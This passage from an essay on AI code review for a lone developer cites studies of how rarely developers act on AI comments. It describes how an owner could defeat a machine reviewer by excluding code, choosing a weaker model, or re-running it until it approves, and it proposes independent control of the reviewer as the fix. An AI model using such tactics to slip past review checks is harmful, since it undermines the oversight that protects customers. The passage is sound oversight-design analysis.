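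Monperrus makes exceptions for architecture decisions with lasting consequences, for security-critical parts of regulated systems, and for changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The last exception covers more than it seems to, because many of a small business's requirements exist only in the owner's head, and Maya has temporarily forgotten one of hers. An agent cannot report that it is unsure about customers it has never heard of. A change that can, for example, delete data or take payments should therefore go to a person even if no agent has doubts about it.

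Kamalı and colleagues would keep people at the main decision points of every review and use agents for the preparatory work. The two papers agree about high-risk changes and differ mostly about routine ones. For routine changes, Monperrus's case is stronger for Maya than for a large company, because she has no colleague for an AI reviewer to replace.

### How often developers act on AI comments

A review improves the code only if somebody acts on it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,486 comments from four AI review tools on GitHub and 1,166 comments from people in the same projects. Developers acted on between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool, and on 60% of the human ones. They acted more often on comments from tools that commented on a particular block of code than on comments from tools that commented on a whole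 file.

Those tools mostly ran on models now several generations old, and later figures look better. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex, cites research in which 60–70% of AI comments stayed unresolved, so developers may have dealt with 30–40%. The two measures differ, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), AI reviewers suggested a specific edit in 57% of their conversations, compared with 21% for human reviewers.

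A low rate does not show the comments were wrong, since some were probably too vague or trivial to act on and others may have been right but ignored. But a developer who finds one useful comment in ten will soon start to skim, as people do with permission prompts. On a team, a colleague may notice when somebody dismisses a serious warning, but Maya works alone, so nobody will notice if she does.

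### Who controls the reviewer

Project owners decide how these tools work. Sun and colleagues found that 147 of 178 established projects had changed at least one optional setting. Depending on the tool, the settings include which model does the review, what it looks for and which files it skips. In 37% of the projects, the owners had set up a reviewer that had left no comments.

Most owners presumably had ordinary reasons, such as cost or language. But Maya could use the same settings to exclude the code that handles customer accounts, or switch to a cheaper model that finds less. She could also run the reviewer again until it approves. If it misses a serious fault 30% of the time and each run is independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five runs will approve the change. The true figure would be lower, because runs of one model tend to miss the same faults. An honest developer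 could do this if she were sure the change was fine and took the objection for a glitch.

A capable machine reviewer can therefore catch Maya's mistakes, but it offers no protection against Maya, who can ignore or replace it. If she uses another company's model, the reviewer will have been trained differently, but she will still control it. The company sends its findings to her and has no reason to tell her customers.

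Maya can change this by letting somebody else run the reviewer. Her swap partner could set it up under an account that Maya does not control, choose its model and instructions, and receive the reports directly. The reviewer could then read all 200 of a quarter's changes, while the partner had time for only 20. In Song's experiment, a single review by GPT-5.4 found about 40% of the planted errors. At that rate, the chance of catching one bad change among the 200 would rise from 6.5% to about 40%, provided the partner recognized the warning as real. That would take some patience, because about seven in ten of GPT-5.4's findings did not match any planted error. If the partner also held the permission to release risky changes, Maya could not ship one until the two of them had settled the objection.
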